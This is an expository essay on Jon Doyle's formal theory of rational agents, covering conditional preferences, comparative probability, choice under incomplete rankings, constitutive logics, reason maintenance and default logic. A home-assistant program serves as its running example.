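On this reading, wanting both A and B also doesn't always mean wanting A and wanting B separately. Suppose two robots stand at the ends of a table laid for dinner. It is best if both lift, next best if neither does, worse if only the left one lifts, and worst if only the right one does. Their designer wants both ends lifted but does not want the left end lifted, other things equal, because lifting it alone is worse than leaving the table where it is. Planning programs often split the goal "A and B" into two separate goals. Doyle and colleagues point out that this can lead to choices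 that conflict with the preferences behind the original goal.

Whether a proposition counts as desired, other things being equal, depends on which other things are held fixed. In Wellman and Doyle's example, someone prefers to be out of the rain, prefers wearing a raincoat when she is in the rain, and prefers not wearing it otherwise. If we describe worlds by whether she wears the coat and whether she is in the rain, she desires neither wearing the coat nor leaving it off. But if we replace whether she is in the rain with the facts "wearing the coat and dry" and "no coat and dry", and hold those fixed, the result changes. Putting the coat on when it is dry changes both facts, so a dry world with the coat and a dry world without it are never alike in every other respect. Only rainy worlds are left to compare, so wearing the coat now counts as a desire, even though her ranking of the worlds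 is the same.

Wellman and Doyle show that this can happen with any proposition that is neither a desire nor the opposite of one, unless the agent is indifferent to it however we describe the worlds. They suggest replacing such a goal with a more basic one, such as staying dry, or making it conditional on being in the rain. There is also a dispute about whether "other things equal" should mean "other things normal". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man may prefer red wine to white, but not if only the red is poisoned. We can handle this by comparing equally poisonous bottles, or by ignoring poison because it is abnormal.

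Computer scientists store conditional preferences of this kind in *CP-nets*, short for conditional preference networks. Each variable has a table that ranks its values, and the ranking may depend on other variables. A network for the raincoat has one table that ranks dry above rain and another that ranks coat above no coat in rain and no coat above coat when dry. Comparing worlds that differ in one variable then gives a ranking of all four, from best to worst: dry without a coat, dry with a coat, rain with a coat, and rain without a coat. With many variables, the tables are much shorter than a full ranking, since twenty yes-or-no variables give more than a million worlds. In larger networks, though, the tables often leave some pairs of worlds unranked.

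### Desirability and degrees of desire

A desire in this sense may still be bad for the agent to achieve on average. The woman with the sunny working days desires sun, other things equal, yet expects a worse day when she hears that it is sunny. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey took this second kind of judgement as basic in *The Logic of Decision*. He assigned a *desirability* to every proposition, and required that if A and B cannot both be true, then:

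D(A or B) = [P(A) × D(A) + P(B) × D(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

The desirability of a proposition is thus an average over the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If half of all days are sunny, a sunny holiday has probability 0.05 and a sunny working day 0.45. The desirability of sun is (0.05 × 10 + 0.45 × 3) / 0.5, which is 3.7 as before.

Jeffrey's measure therefore depends on beliefs as well as utilities. If the woman learns that her firm now gives her half of all sunny days and half of all rainy days off, the desirability of sun rises to 6.5 and that of rain falls to 4. Her preference reverses, although her utilities haven't changed. An agent that stored "rain over sun" as a separate attitude would have to notice that a change in its beliefs had made that preference out of date. A preference for sun with other things equal doesn't have this problem, and Doyle and colleagues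 see it as an advantage that their rules need no probabilities.

Desirability can also mislead an agent that can control the outcome. Suppose the woman could switch the weather without affecting her holidays. She should choose sun, since it makes each kind of day better. Rain has the higher desirability because it is evidence that she is on holiday, but making it rain would not give her a holiday. Comparing sun and rain with other things equal therefore leads to the better choice here. It would lead to the worse choice if sun caused her firm to stay open.

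In Jeffrey's theory, an agent's preferences don't generally determine its likelihoods. Steele and Stefánsson (2025) point out in *Notes to Decision Theory* that the preferences fit more than one probability function. On the domain Jeffrey's theory uses, where every proposition divides into less probable ones, any two different probability functions rank some pair of propositions differently. Two agents could therefore have the same preferences but different likelihood rankings, which is a good reason for Doyle to store preferences and likelihoods separately.

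The *graded BDI* models of Ana Casali, Lluís Godo and Carles Sierra attach a degree between 0 and 1 to each belief, desire and intention. The degree of a belief can be its probability. The degree of a positive desire is the minimum satisfaction the agent would get if the desired proposition were true. If we divide the woman's utilities by ten, she desires sun to degree 0.3 and rain to degree 0.2, because those are the values of the worst sunny and worst rainy worlds. The degree of an intention depends on how much the agent desires the result, how strongly it believes that a plan will achieve it, and the plan's cost.

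These models also keep positive desires separate from negative ones, which represent what the agent rejects. John's program might strongly want fresh air and strongly reject a cold draught, while not caring which lamp is on. If it had only one number for each proposition, opening the window might score near zero, as switching lamps would. With two numbers, it can recognise that opening the window needs some thought. However, using numbers makes any two positive desires comparable, even if the designer had no basis for comparing them. Doyle's quasi-orders allow an agent to leave such pairs unranked.

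### When do likelihoods give probabilities?

The choice of lifting matters just as much for likelihoods. Suppose a die is biased so that six is slightly more likely than any other face. If we rank propositions by their most likely worlds, rolling a six is more likely than not rolling one. Ranking them by probability reverses the order, because the probabilities of the other five faces add up.

An agent can rank propositions by likelihood without assigning them numbers. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed conditions for when some assignment of probabilities fits such a ranking, and *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (van Eijck and Renne, 2014) sets them out for a finite set of worlds. The ranking must be complete and transitive. The impossible proposition must rank no higher than any other, and strictly below the proposition that is true in every world. Adding the same worlds to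 two propositions that contain none of them must leave their order unchanged. For example, if rain is at least as likely as snow, then "rain or sun" is at least as likely as "snow or sun", assuming that only one of the three can happen.

Every probability function gives a ranking that satisfies these conditions, and de Finetti conjectured that every ranking that satisfies them comes from a probability function. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg refuted this in 1959. Suppose exactly one of five faults, a to e, has stopped John's heater, and the program makes four comparisons:

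{c} < {a, b}

{b, d} < {a, c}

{a, e} < {b, c}

{a, b, c} < {d, e}

The first line means that the fault is less likely to be c than to be a or b. Kraft and colleagues showed that one can extend these comparisons to a complete ranking that satisfies all of de Finetti's conditions. But no probabilities fit the comparisons. The probabilities on the left add up to the same total as those on the right, because both totals count a, b and c twice each and d and e once each. Yet every left side is supposed to be smaller than its right side, so the left total would have to be smaller.

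Doyle's test for consistent likelihoods misses this, and so does the corrected test that closes all the comparisons together. The eight propositions in the list are all different, so the comparisons form no chains. His test also allows an agent to rank "John is out and it is raining" above "John is out", since he requires only that a likelihood be a quasi-order. He mentions some further conditions but does not adopt them.

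The missing condition, which the logician Dana Scott put into its usual form in 1964, generalises the counting argument. It applies to any two lists of propositions of the same length, X₁ to Xₘ and Y₁ to Yₘ, such that every world belongs to as many of the Xs as of the Ys. If each X is at most as likely as the corresponding Y, then each pair must be equally likely. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) describes this as an infinite list of axioms, one for each length m. Together with completeness and the conditions on the impossible proposition, this condition guarantees that there are probabilities that match the ranking.

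These results assume a complete ranking, whereas an agent like Doyle's will have compared only some propositions. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) treats incomplete rankings as a separate problem. When there are few worlds, a program can handle this problem by giving each world an unknown probability, writing every comparison as an inequality, and using standard methods for linear inequalities to find a solution or show that none exists. The comparisons among the five faults fail this check immediately. However, the number of worlds grows exponentially with the number of separate facts, so the check soon requires a lot of computation.

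An agent that has probabilities still can't simply believe whatever is more likely than not, the notion of belief that van Eijck and Renne study. Suppose three equally good horses run a race and one must win. Each has a two-thirds chance of losing, so the agent would believe of each horse that it will lose. No world makes all three beliefs true, and they fail Doyle's test for absolute beliefs. Doyle suggests a weaker link between belief and probability, in which nothing an agent doubts should be more likely than something it believes. An agent can meet this condition by having no belief about which horses will lose.

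### Choosing with incomplete rankings

When an agent leaves some propositions unranked, many different numerical scales fit its attitudes. Doyle collects all the utility functions that fit into a set û and all the probability functions that fit into a set p̂. A utility function fits if it never assigns a lower number to a proposition that ranks at least as high. (This also lets in a function that assigns the same number to everything. One should add that strictly better propositions must get strictly higher numbers.)

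He then proposes a rule for rational choice. An action a is rational if, for every other action a′, every u and u′ in û, and every p and p′ in p̂:

EU(a; u, p) ≥ EU(a′; u′, p′)

Doyle concedes that this condition is very strong and that often no action will satisfy it, which he attributes to the agent's incomplete attitudes. But the rule fails even when the agent's preferences are complete, because it can measure the two actions on different scales.

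The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory gives the example of someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday destination. She is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we assign 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff, Bangkok must get 3/4. We could also assign 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff, and then Bangkok would get 4. Her preferences determine the relative sizes of the gaps between the three values, but the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary.

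Suppose she must choose between Cardiff and Amsterdam. On the first scale Cardiff is worth 1. On another scale that fits equally well, Amsterdam is worth 2 and Cardiff 3. Doyle's rule compares Cardiff's 1 on the first scale with Amsterdam's 2 on the second, so Cardiff is not rational, although she prefers it. This is like concluding that a day at 50 degrees Fahrenheit is warmer than one at 20 degrees Celsius. Adding a large enough constant to u′ rules out any action in the same way, so no action is ever rational if there are at least two actions and some probabilities fit. If no probabilities fit, as with the five faults, p̂ is empty and every action is rational because there is nothing to check.

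The obvious repair is to use the same functions on both sides:

EU(a; u, p) ≥ EU(a′; u, p), for every a′, every u in û and every p in p̂

A constant now raises both sides equally, so it makes no difference. Wellman and Doyle follow this pattern when they derive preferences from goals. If an agent's goals can vary independently, one outcome ranks above another exactly when every preference order that fits the goals ranks it higher.

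Fixing the ends of the scale would deal with the constants, but Doyle's rule would still be too strict. Suppose Amsterdam is fixed at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and the traveller has decided only that Bangkok is worth something between 0.2 and 0.8. She can choose a plain ticket to Bangkok or a mixed ticket that takes her to Bangkok with probability 0.9 and to Cardiff with probability 0.1. If Bangkok is worth m, the mixed ticket is worth 0.9m + 0.1, which is more than m for every value she allows, so she should take it. Doyle's rule would compare the mixed ticket at m = 0.2, where it is worth 0.28, with the plain ticket at m = 0.8, and so would not rank the mixed ticket above the plain one.

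The repaired rule still leaves some choices open. If the alternative to Bangkok is a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam, worth 0.5, then Bangkok is better when m is above 0.5 and worse when it is below, so neither option is at least as good as the other on every scale. The rule also leaves the walker's choice about the umbrella open if we know only how she ranks the outcomes, because changing the distances between her utilities changed which act was best.

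An agent in this position has to use a weaker rule. It might keep every option that no single rival beats on all the scales, or only those options that are best on at least one scale. The two rules give different results for a third ticket that leads to Bangkok with probability 0.5, Cardiff with 0.2 and Amsterdam with 0.3, and is therefore worth 0.5m + 0.2. This ticket beats the Bangkok ticket when m is below 0.4 and the coin toss when m is above 0.6, so neither rival beats it on every scale and the first rule keeps it. But it is not the best of the three at any value of m, so the second rule rejects it. Choosing it seems hard to justify, which favours the second, stricter rule.

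Doyle himself suggests that the agent adopt temporary likelihoods and preferences so that it can act. But the agent should not adopt new ones at every step. The flat-hunter, for example, might move from the cheap distant flat to the expensive nearby one, and later move back at ten euros more in rent than before. Each move looks permissible because she can't rank the flats she is choosing between, but she ends up paying more for the flat she started with. She would have avoided this if she had formed an intention to stay in the nearby flat and kept to it. Intentions are therefore especially useful to an agent whose preferences are incomplete.

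### What does a priority rank?

In Doyle's account of deliberate action, priorities determine the order in which an agent carries out its intentions. But people also use "priority" to mean urgency (how soon something has to happen) or importance (how much it matters).

Suppose it is eight o'clock and John's program intends to file his tax return, which takes an hour and is due at midnight, and to order milk, which takes two minutes and has to happen by five past eight. The tax return is more important, but the milk is more urgent. The program should order the milk first, because it then has time for both. If it uses its ranking by importance as a schedule, it will start on the tax return and miss the milk for no benefit. Now suppose its battery will last for only one of the two tasks. If it chooses the task that comes first in the schedule, it will order the milk, and John will pay a fine.

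The program therefore needs each task's importance, duration and deadline, and it can work out a good order from these. The order alone is not enough to decide what to give up when something goes wrong. Doyle's preferences could supply the importance, but only if the designer keeps them separate from the priorities.

Logicians who study preference often use "priority" to mean only importance. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice is buying a house and cares most about cost, then quality, then neighbourhood. She compares two houses on cost, considers quality only if they tie, and considers neighbourhood only if they tie again. If both are cheap and badly built, she takes the one in the better neighbourhood. Her ranking is not an order in time, except perhaps in how she thinks about the choice. It is rigid, because a house that just fits her budget beats one that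 just exceeds it, however much better the second is in other ways. A designer who gave John's program priorities of this kind would make it neglect the milk for even the smallest improvement to the tax return.

Doyle sometimes moves between these senses. His examples of priorities include the "conflict resolution" rules in *production systems*, which are programs made of rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". When several rules apply, the system may choose the one that comes earliest in a list, the most specific one, or the one that became applicable most recently. In the same passage he calls these criteria preferences. They determine which rule runs next, and the others may never run. Suppose one rule tells the program to shut an open window when the flat is cold, and another tells it to run a fan by an open window when the air is stale. If the program shuts the window first,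 the condition for the fan no longer holds. Doyle notes that postponing such an intention may amount to abandoning it. The order in which the rules run then decides which result John gets, though the designer may never have considered which of the two was more important.

A priority between propositions can be hard to interpret even when it only means order in time. If John's program plans to have the heater on at night and off during the day, "on" comes before "off" tonight, and "off" comes before "on" tomorrow. These two priorities contradict each other unless they rank particular occasions, such as the heater being on tonight and being off tomorrow morning. Doyle would also have to specify what a tie means. Two intentions might tie because the agent should carry them out at the same time, as when two robots lift a table, or because their order doesn't matter. A robot that confused these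 would either wait needlessly for the other robot or tip the table by lifting its end alone.

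## What is a constitutive logic, and which states does it allow?

The consistency tests described so far depend on what attitudes mean. To check its beliefs, John's program would have to look for a possible world in which all of them are true, which can take more computation than the program has available. Doyle therefore adds conditions that only restrict which attitudes may be stored together. A designer might decide, for example, that the program never stores "the window is open" and "the window is shut" at the same time. The program can enforce this by checking its memory, without considering what the two sentences mean.

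Doyle thinks of these conditions as the agent's *constitution*, because they are part of its makeup. They determine which subsets of Att, the set of attitudes it could hold, are possible states. If they exclude some subsets, some changes of attitude follow automatically from others. Suppose the program must always hold exactly one of the two beliefs about the window. It believes the window is open, and a sensor leads it to add the belief that the window is shut. No possible state contains both beliefs, so the program loses the old one at the same moment, without considering whether to drop it.

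Doyle's *Mental Constitutions and Limited Rationality* (1989) defends restricting a rational agent in this way, although decision theorists usually assume that any consistent set of beliefs and preferences is open to an agent. Its example is Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. What looks best now may be bad in the long run, and working this out again every time takes a lot of effort. It is also easier to act on a lesson than to remember how one learned it.

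In Doyle's account, an agent's constitution has a fixed part, the *constitutive logic*, and a part the agent can amend, made up of rules it adopts for itself.

### Information systems

Doyle takes the form of the constitutive logic from Dana Scott, who used *information systems* in 1982 to describe types of data in computing. An information system consists of a set of data objects, a collection of finite sets of them that count as consistent, and an entailment relation. In Doyle's theory the data objects are the attitudes in Att. If X is a consistent set of attitudes, X ⊢ y means that an agent that holds everything in X must also hold y. Scott's axioms are:

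1. Every subset of a consistent set is consistent.
2. Every attitude is consistent on its own.
3. If a consistent set entails an attitude, the set is still consistent after adding that attitude.
4. A consistent set entails each of its members.
5. If Y entails everything in X, and X entails z, then Y entails z.

An infinite set is consistent if all its finite subsets are consistent. A set is *closed* if it contains everything its subsets entail. Every state of the agent must be closed and consistent.

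The last two axioms imply that adding attitudes never cancels an entailment. Suppose X entails y, and Y is a consistent set that contains X. Then Y entails every member of X by axiom 4, so it entails y by axiom 5. Logicians call this property *monotonicity*, and it limits what an information system can express.

The attitudes can include intentions as well as beliefs. For example, a designer could make the intention to run the window motor entail the belief that the motor works, though the axioms don't determine whether an agent ought to work this way.

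### How strong should the logic be?

Suppose the program can hold only four beliefs:

- p: it is raining
- i: if it is raining, the windowsill is wet
- q: the windowsill is wet
- n: the windowsill is not wet

These four beliefs have sixteen subsets. The number that are possible states depends on the logic:

| Constitutive logic | Possible states |
|---|---|
| Every set is consistent and entails only its own members | 16 |
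| The same, except that q and n conflict | 12 |
| In addition, p and i entail q | 10 |
| Full propositional logic | 8 |

With the weakest logic, the program does no automatic reasoning. With the next one, it avoids open contradictions but can still believe p, i and n together, because it doesn't infer q from p and i. The third logic includes *Modus Ponens*, the rule that takes us from "p" and "if p then q" to "q", so a program that believes i and learns p also comes to believe q. It can't believe p, i and n together, because adding q would produce an open contradiction, which axiom 3 forbids. Full propositional logic excludes two more sets, because it treats "if p then q" as true whenever q is true, so the program can't believe q without i.

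The logic doesn't always determine what the program should do. If the program believes i and n and then learns p, it has to give something up, but the logic allows it to drop either i or n.

Doyle lists Modus Ponens among the possible entailment relations, but his short definition covers only what follows in a single step, which violates axiom 5. For example, the beliefs "p", "if p then q" and "if q then r" entail q in one step, and q together with the last belief entails r. By axiom 5, the original three beliefs must then entail r, even though reaching it takes two steps. An appendix to Doyle's report avoids the problem by allowing chains of steps. Because of axiom 5, a state that has to contain the conclusion of every single step also has to contain the conclusion of every chain, so no information system can limit an agent to short chains of reasoning.

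The philosopher Gilbert Harman raised the related worry that repeated use of an obvious rule can lead to unobvious results. A program that had to be closed under Modus Ponens might have to hold hard theorems as soon as it held the axioms. Full deduction is worse still, because in first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some") no program can always determine whether a conclusion follows. An agent with limited time needs a logic whose chains of inference end quickly.

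One way to get such a logic is to use a small number of what Harman calls immediate implications, such as "if today is Tuesday, tomorrow is Wednesday". This isn't a truth of logic, but most people find it more obvious than most of those truths. Doyle's *Constructive Belief and Rational Representation* (1989) points out that an agent can do less with an implication stored as a rule than with the same implication stored as a belief. The rule lets the agent infer that tomorrow is Wednesday if today is Tuesday, but not that today isn't Tuesday if tomorrow isn't Wednesday. Even simple rules can require too much storage, though. If each date in a calendar entailed the next, an agent that stored one date would have to store infinitely many.

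At the other extreme, a designer can define the logic from the contents of attitudes, so that a set of beliefs entails any belief that is true in every world where the whole set is true. The program would then have to believe every necessary truth it could store.

A weak logic also has a drawback. A program that could hold p, i and n together might leave papers on a wet windowsill, and it would have to reason deliberately to discover its mistake. Doyle uses this to explain the difference between novices and experts. A novice has to take every step consciously and keep track of her place, while an expert makes most of the same inferences automatically.

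### Rules that an agent adopts for itself

Doyle calls the amendable rules *constitutive intentions*, which are intentions about the agent's own mind that it always and immediately follows. An ordinary intention to shut the window ends when the window is shut, but a constitutive intention stays in force until the agent abandons it. It must be simple enough for the agent to follow without working out how to carry it out. For example, the agent might adopt a rule to believe that John is tired whenever it believes that he worked late.

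The content of such a rule x is a set of states, ι(x), and a state S obeys the rule if it belongs to that set. A state is *satisfying* if it obeys every constitutive intention it contains:

S ∈ ι(x), for every constitutive intention x in S

A state doesn't have to satisfy rules it doesn't contain. If the program has never adopted the rule about John's late evenings, it can believe that he worked late without believing that he is tired. Doyle compares this to the philosopher John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which a person's principles and particular judgements agree. Doyle calls an information system together with these constitutive contents a *satisfaction system*, and its states are the sets that are closed, consistent and satisfying.

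Rules of this kind would not have been enough to bind Ulysses, because they restrict only the states that contain them. An agent can escape such a rule by moving to a state without it, so to bind itself it would need a rule about changes of state.

### Simple reasons

The constitutive intentions that Doyle studied most are *simple reasons*, which he introduced in *Some Theories of Reasoned Assumptions* (1983). A simple reason requires the agent to hold an attitude c if it holds every attitude in a set A and none in a set B. He reads this as "A without B gives c", and its content is:

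ι(r) = {S : if A ⊆ S and B ∩ S = ∅, then c ∈ S}

The conclusion can be any kind of attitude. John's program might have these three reasons:

- Believe that John is out if you believe that it is a weekday and do not believe that he is on holiday.
- Want fresh air if you believe that the air is stale and do not believe that there is smoke outside.
- Intend to shut the window if you believe that it is raining and do not intend to air the flat.

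The program can apply the reason about John if it finds no belief in its memory that he is on holiday. It doesn't need evidence that he isn't. This lets it make a quick assumption, which it may have to withdraw if it later learns that he is on holiday. Reasoning is *nonmonotonic* when gaining one attitude can make the agent lose another.

Two simple reasons can also compete. Suppose the program can get the window shut by using its motor or by sending John a message. Let a be the intention to use the motor and b the intention to send the message. The program has a motor reason, "a unless b", and a message reason, "b unless a". In both cases A is empty, so the only condition is that the other intention is absent. There are four combinations to check:

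| Intentions held | Motor reason | Message reason | Satisfying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Broken | Broken | No |
| a only | Obeyed | Obeyed | Yes |
| b only | Obeyed | Obeyed | Yes |
| a and b | Obeyed | Obeyed | Yes |

If the program has neither intention, each reason requires it to form one. If it has only a, it obeys the motor reason, and the message reason doesn't apply. If it has both intentions, neither reason applies, so it obeys both. But it will then run the motor and bother John, and neither reason gives it grounds for doing so.

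Both reasons have the same content, since each excludes exactly the states with neither a nor b. If an attitude were only its content, "use the motor unless you send a message" and "send a message unless you use the motor" would be the same attitude. Doyle's *Reasoned Assumptions and Rational Psychology* (1994) separates them by adding a preference to each reason. Among states that contain everything in A and satisfy the reason, the preference ranks those with nothing from B above the others. The motor reason therefore ranks having only a highest, and the message reason ranks having only b highest. Under the motor reason, having both intentions ranks below having only a, and under the message reason it ranks no higher than having only a.

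Doyle's *Reasoned Assumptions and Pareto Optimality* (1985) explains the connection with preferences by comparing a set of reasons to a group of people writing a guest list. Each person has one condition, such as "if we invite Ann and not Bob, we should invite Carol", and cares only whether the list meets it. A list is *Pareto optimal* if no other list would please someone more without pleasing someone else less. Inviting everyone meets all the conditions, so if a list breaks someone's condition, switching to inviting everyone would please that person more and nobody less. The Pareto optimal lists are therefore exactly the ones that meet every condition, just as the satisfying states are the ones that obey every reason they contain.

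### Attitudes without support

Suppose the program has the reason "a unless a", where a is the intention to use the motor. If the program lacks a, the reason applies and requires it to have a, so every satisfying state with this reason contains a. But once the program has a, the reason no longer applies, and nothing else the program holds supports the intention.

Programs called *truth maintenance systems* exclude such states. Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes one that stores reasons for the attitudes of another program, including rules about what to believe, want and do. It has to find a state that satisfies all these reasons and is *grounded*, or well founded, which means that every attitude in it has a non-circular argument from what the program was given.

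Doyle's *The Ins and Outs of Reason Maintenance* (1983) gives an exact test of whether a state is grounded. The test starts with the given attitudes, including the reasons themselves. It then adds the conclusion of every reason whose A is already present and whose B has no members in the state under test, and repeats this until there is nothing more to add. The state is grounded if the result is the whole state.

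The test gives the right results for the motor and the message. For the state with only a, the test starts with the two reasons. The motor reason applies because b isn't in the state, so the test adds a. The message reason doesn't apply because a is in the state. The result is the state itself, so the state is grounded. The state with only b passes in the same way. If the state contains both intentions, neither reason applies and the test adds nothing, so the state fails. The state with a and "a unless a" fails in the same way.

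The rule against circles matters when attitudes support each other. Suppose one reason makes the program believe that John is in if it believes that the lights are on, and another makes it believe that the lights are on if it believes that John is in. If the program held both beliefs, each would have a reason that applies. But neither reason can apply first, so the test rejects this state unless one of the beliefs was given or has other support.

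Sometimes a set of sensible reasons has no grounded state. Suppose the program could also ask a neighbour to shut the window. It intends to use the motor unless it intends to message John, to message John unless it intends to ask the neighbour, and to ask the neighbour unless it intends to use the motor. Every satisfying state must contain at least two of the three intentions. If it contains exactly two, one of them blocks the reason for the other. If it contains all three, none of the reasons applies. A designer could easily create such a loop by writing the reasons at different times.

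Doyle showed that a program can check a state for groundedness in time proportional to the cube of the number of attitudes. He did not know a fast way to find a grounded state. Deciding whether one exists turned out to be NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Doyle came to prefer the name *reason maintenance*, since these systems don't check whether beliefs are true or even logically consistent. Simple reasons can't exclude an attitude, because a state that contained every attitude would obey all such reasons. To prevent a combination, the user has to mark an item as a contradiction and add a reason that leads from the combination to that item. The system then looks for a state without that item.

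The 1994 theory instead counts an item with the content "a unless a" as an unconditional reason for a, because Doyle requires the conditions, exceptions and conclusion of a simple reason to have no members in common. The program may then hold a with full support. The older treatment seems more useful to a programmer, because the lack of a grounded state shows that something is wrong with the reason.

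### Default logic and nonmonotonic logic

Two logics of assumptions appeared in 1980, the *nonmonotonic logic* of Drew McDermott and Doyle and Raymond Reiter's *default logic*. Both can translate simple reasons, but they replace the absence of an attitude with a consistency condition. "Assume that John is out unless you believe that he is in" becomes, roughly, "assume that John is out if this is consistent with everything you accept".

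These conditions can give different results. Suppose the program believes that John's phone is on the hall table, and that he is in whenever his phone is there. Its constitutive logic is so weak that the program hasn't concluded that he is in. The simple reason applies because that conclusion is absent from memory, so the program wrongly assumes that he is out. Reiter's rule would block the assumption because the program's beliefs imply that he is in.

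Reiter's rule leads to a better conclusion here, but applying it may take a lot of work, and in first-order logic no procedure can always decide whether a set of sentences is consistent. Doyle objects that assumptions are supposed to save effort. If the program's beliefs were already closed under full deduction, the two conditions would agree, because a belief would be absent exactly when it didn't follow from the others. Choosing between the conditions therefore means deciding how much deduction the program should do before making an assumption.

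Doyle also objects that consistency is the wrong condition for desires. A reason such as "want fresh air unless you want warmth" can be useful even if the flat could have both fresh air and warmth. And an agent with inconsistent information still has to form assumptions, whereas in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. He accepts much of the blame for these problems, as one of the inventors of nonmonotonic logic.

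*Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (1987) proposes that defaults are preferences for making certain assumptions and that reasons are conditional intentions to draw certain conclusions. This helps explain why people can keep defaults that conflict. In a standard example, Richard Nixon was both a Quaker, which is a reason to assume he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which is a reason to assume he wasn't. If these defaults were statements about all Quakers and all Republicans, one of them would have to be false. If they are policies for making assumptions, we can keep both and decide what to assume about Nixon.

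However, evidence also bears on whether an agent should have such a policy. If most Quakers stopped being pacifists, it would be a mistake to keep assuming that each new Quaker was a pacifist. Doyle grants that high probabilities can justify adopting a default, but a simple reason doesn't include the grounds for adopting it. The program would need separate beliefs about Quakers to determine when to abandon the default.

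### Rules about changes

A constitutive intention can also concern the step from one state to the next. Such a step is satisfying if it obeys every rule of this kind in the earlier state. An agent could therefore adopt a rule that requires the next state to contain the same rule. Every later state would then contain it, so the agent could never drop it, even if it was a mistake.

The most familiar rules about changes are the production rules of production systems. Doyle treats each one as a condition on the current state with a list of attitudes to add and a list to delete. If a production rule makes the program intend to shut the window because it is raining, the intention remains until something deletes it, even if the program stops believing that it is raining. The same intention would lose its support at that point if it came from a simple reason. "If a is absent, add a" is also a sensible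 production rule, because the absence comes before the addition, whereas "a unless a" is a defective reason.

Production rules conflict when one adds an attitude that another deletes. Suppose the program has these rules:

- Cold rule: if the flat is cold, add the intention to keep the window shut and delete the intention to air the flat.
- Stale-air rule: if the air is stale, add the intention to air the flat.
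- Lamp rule: if it is dark, add the intention to turn on the lamp.

On a cold, dark evening with stale air, no next state can obey all three rules. Doyle calls a set of rules compatible if none of them deletes anything that any of them adds. But compatible rules can still be impossible to follow together. Suppose one rule adds the belief that the window is open and another adds the belief that it is shut. Neither deletes anything, but the constitutive logic might forbid a state containing both beliefs.

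*Constitutive priorities* resolve conflicts by postponing some of the rules. If the cold rule has priority over the stale-air rule, the program follows the cold rule and the lamp rule now and leaves the stale-air rule for later. A postponed rule may never run, even if its condition continues to hold. If the flat stays cold, the cold rule takes priority again at the next step, so the program may never air the flat. A designer can prevent this by not letting a rule run twice on the same unchanged belief.

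If priorities leave a conflict unresolved, the program can use *constitutive preferences* to choose the best set of rules that it can follow together. In the example, it can combine the lamp rule with either the cold rule or the stale-air rule. If it prefers fresh air to warmth, it follows the lamp rule and the stale-air rule. Unlike a priority, this preference doesn't schedule the cold rule for later, though the rule may apply again if the flat is still cold.

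Comparing every set of rules would take too long if there were many, so Doyle restricts constitutive preferences to a small, simple group that the agent always follows. He suggests checking each new preference against the existing ones before the agent adopts it. His check covers only strict comparisons, so it could miss a cycle that includes ties. The program should instead use the stronger test, which takes the transitive closure of all the comparisons, including ties.

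### Could a logic replace the rules?

An agent's possible states depend on both its logic and the rules it has adopted. In 1988 Doyle left open whether the rules were necessary, that is, whether for every satisfaction system there is an information system with the same states. He allowed the satisfying states to be either all the closed and consistent sets of the information system or only the *total* ones, which no other closed and consistent set contains.

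A year later, Doyle wrote that nonmonotonic rules cannot be moved into the constitutive logic. In 1994 he still had no complete account of how satisfaction systems differ from information systems, but he gave one example. A satisfaction system can contain an attitude that no state may include, but an information system can't, because each of its attitudes is consistent on its own and forms a possible state together with everything it entails.

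The example of the motor and the message answers the 1988 question, provided the states have to be exactly the same sets of attitudes. Suppose the satisfaction system has the weakest logic, so that only the two reasons restrict its states. One satisfying state contains the two reasons and the intention a, and another contains the two reasons and the intention b. Their overlap contains only the two reasons, and it isn't satisfying. But the overlap of two closed and consistent sets is always closed and consistent, so the satisfying states can't be all the closed and consistent sets of any information system. They can't be the total ones either, because the state with both intentions contains the state with only a, and no total set contains another.

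The answer changes if the designer can add, for each attitude in a finite set, a marker that means the attitude is absent. The designer then lets a collection of attitudes and markers entail whatever holds in every satisfying state that fits it. For example, the motor reason and the marker for the absence of b together entail a. Each satisfying state then corresponds to exactly one total set. But the program has to store a marker for each attitude it lacks, and the designer has to work out the entailments from all the satisfying states at once.

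Rules can't always replace a logic either. The empty state satisfies every rule it contains, because it contains none, so a system with only rules must always allow it. An information system can exclude the empty state by requiring certain background attitudes in every state. Doyle proves that this is the only limitation. If the possible states include the empty one, a designer can reproduce them with rules alone by giving every attitude the same content, the set of all possible states. But then every attitude encodes the entire constitution, and the agent can't amend one rule without changing them all. Simple reasons avoid this because each one mentions only a few attitudes, so the agent can check, adopt or abandon it separately.

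## Which constraints should link beliefs, desires and intentions?

Doyle's consistency tests check each kind of attitude separately. John's program would pass them even if it intended to shut the window and believed nothing could shut it. Doyle mentions that one could also require an agent to believe that what it intends is possible, or even that it will happen. He adopts neither condition, partly because some proposals of this kind are controversial. Later logics of belief, desire and intention are largely attempts to choose such conditions.

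Four constraints come up repeatedly. An agent should intend only what it believes possible. It should not intend what it believes is already true, since nothing would be left to do. It should intend the means it considers necessary for its ends. And it need not intend every side effect it expects. In the standard example, a woman intends to have a tooth filled and believes that this will hurt, but she doesn't intend to be in pain.

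It is hard to require the means without also requiring the side effects. Suppose the woman believes that she will get a filling only if she visits a dentist, and only if she suffers some pain. One might try to derive her intention to visit the dentist from this rule, where the arrow means "implies":

INTEND(φ) ∧ BEL(φ → ψ) → INTEND(ψ)

But the rule also implies that she intends to suffer pain. Without the rule, it doesn't follow that she intends either the visit or the pain. The visit is a means because she will get the filling *by* going there, and an implication between two propositions doesn't express this.

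### Intention as a lasting choice

Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* defines intention in terms of belief, goals, time and action, mainly by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. Each possible world in their logic is a single sequence of events. An agent's belief worlds are those compatible with what she believes, and she selects her goal worlds from among them. She believes whatever is true in all her belief worlds and has as a goal whatever is true in all her goal worlds.

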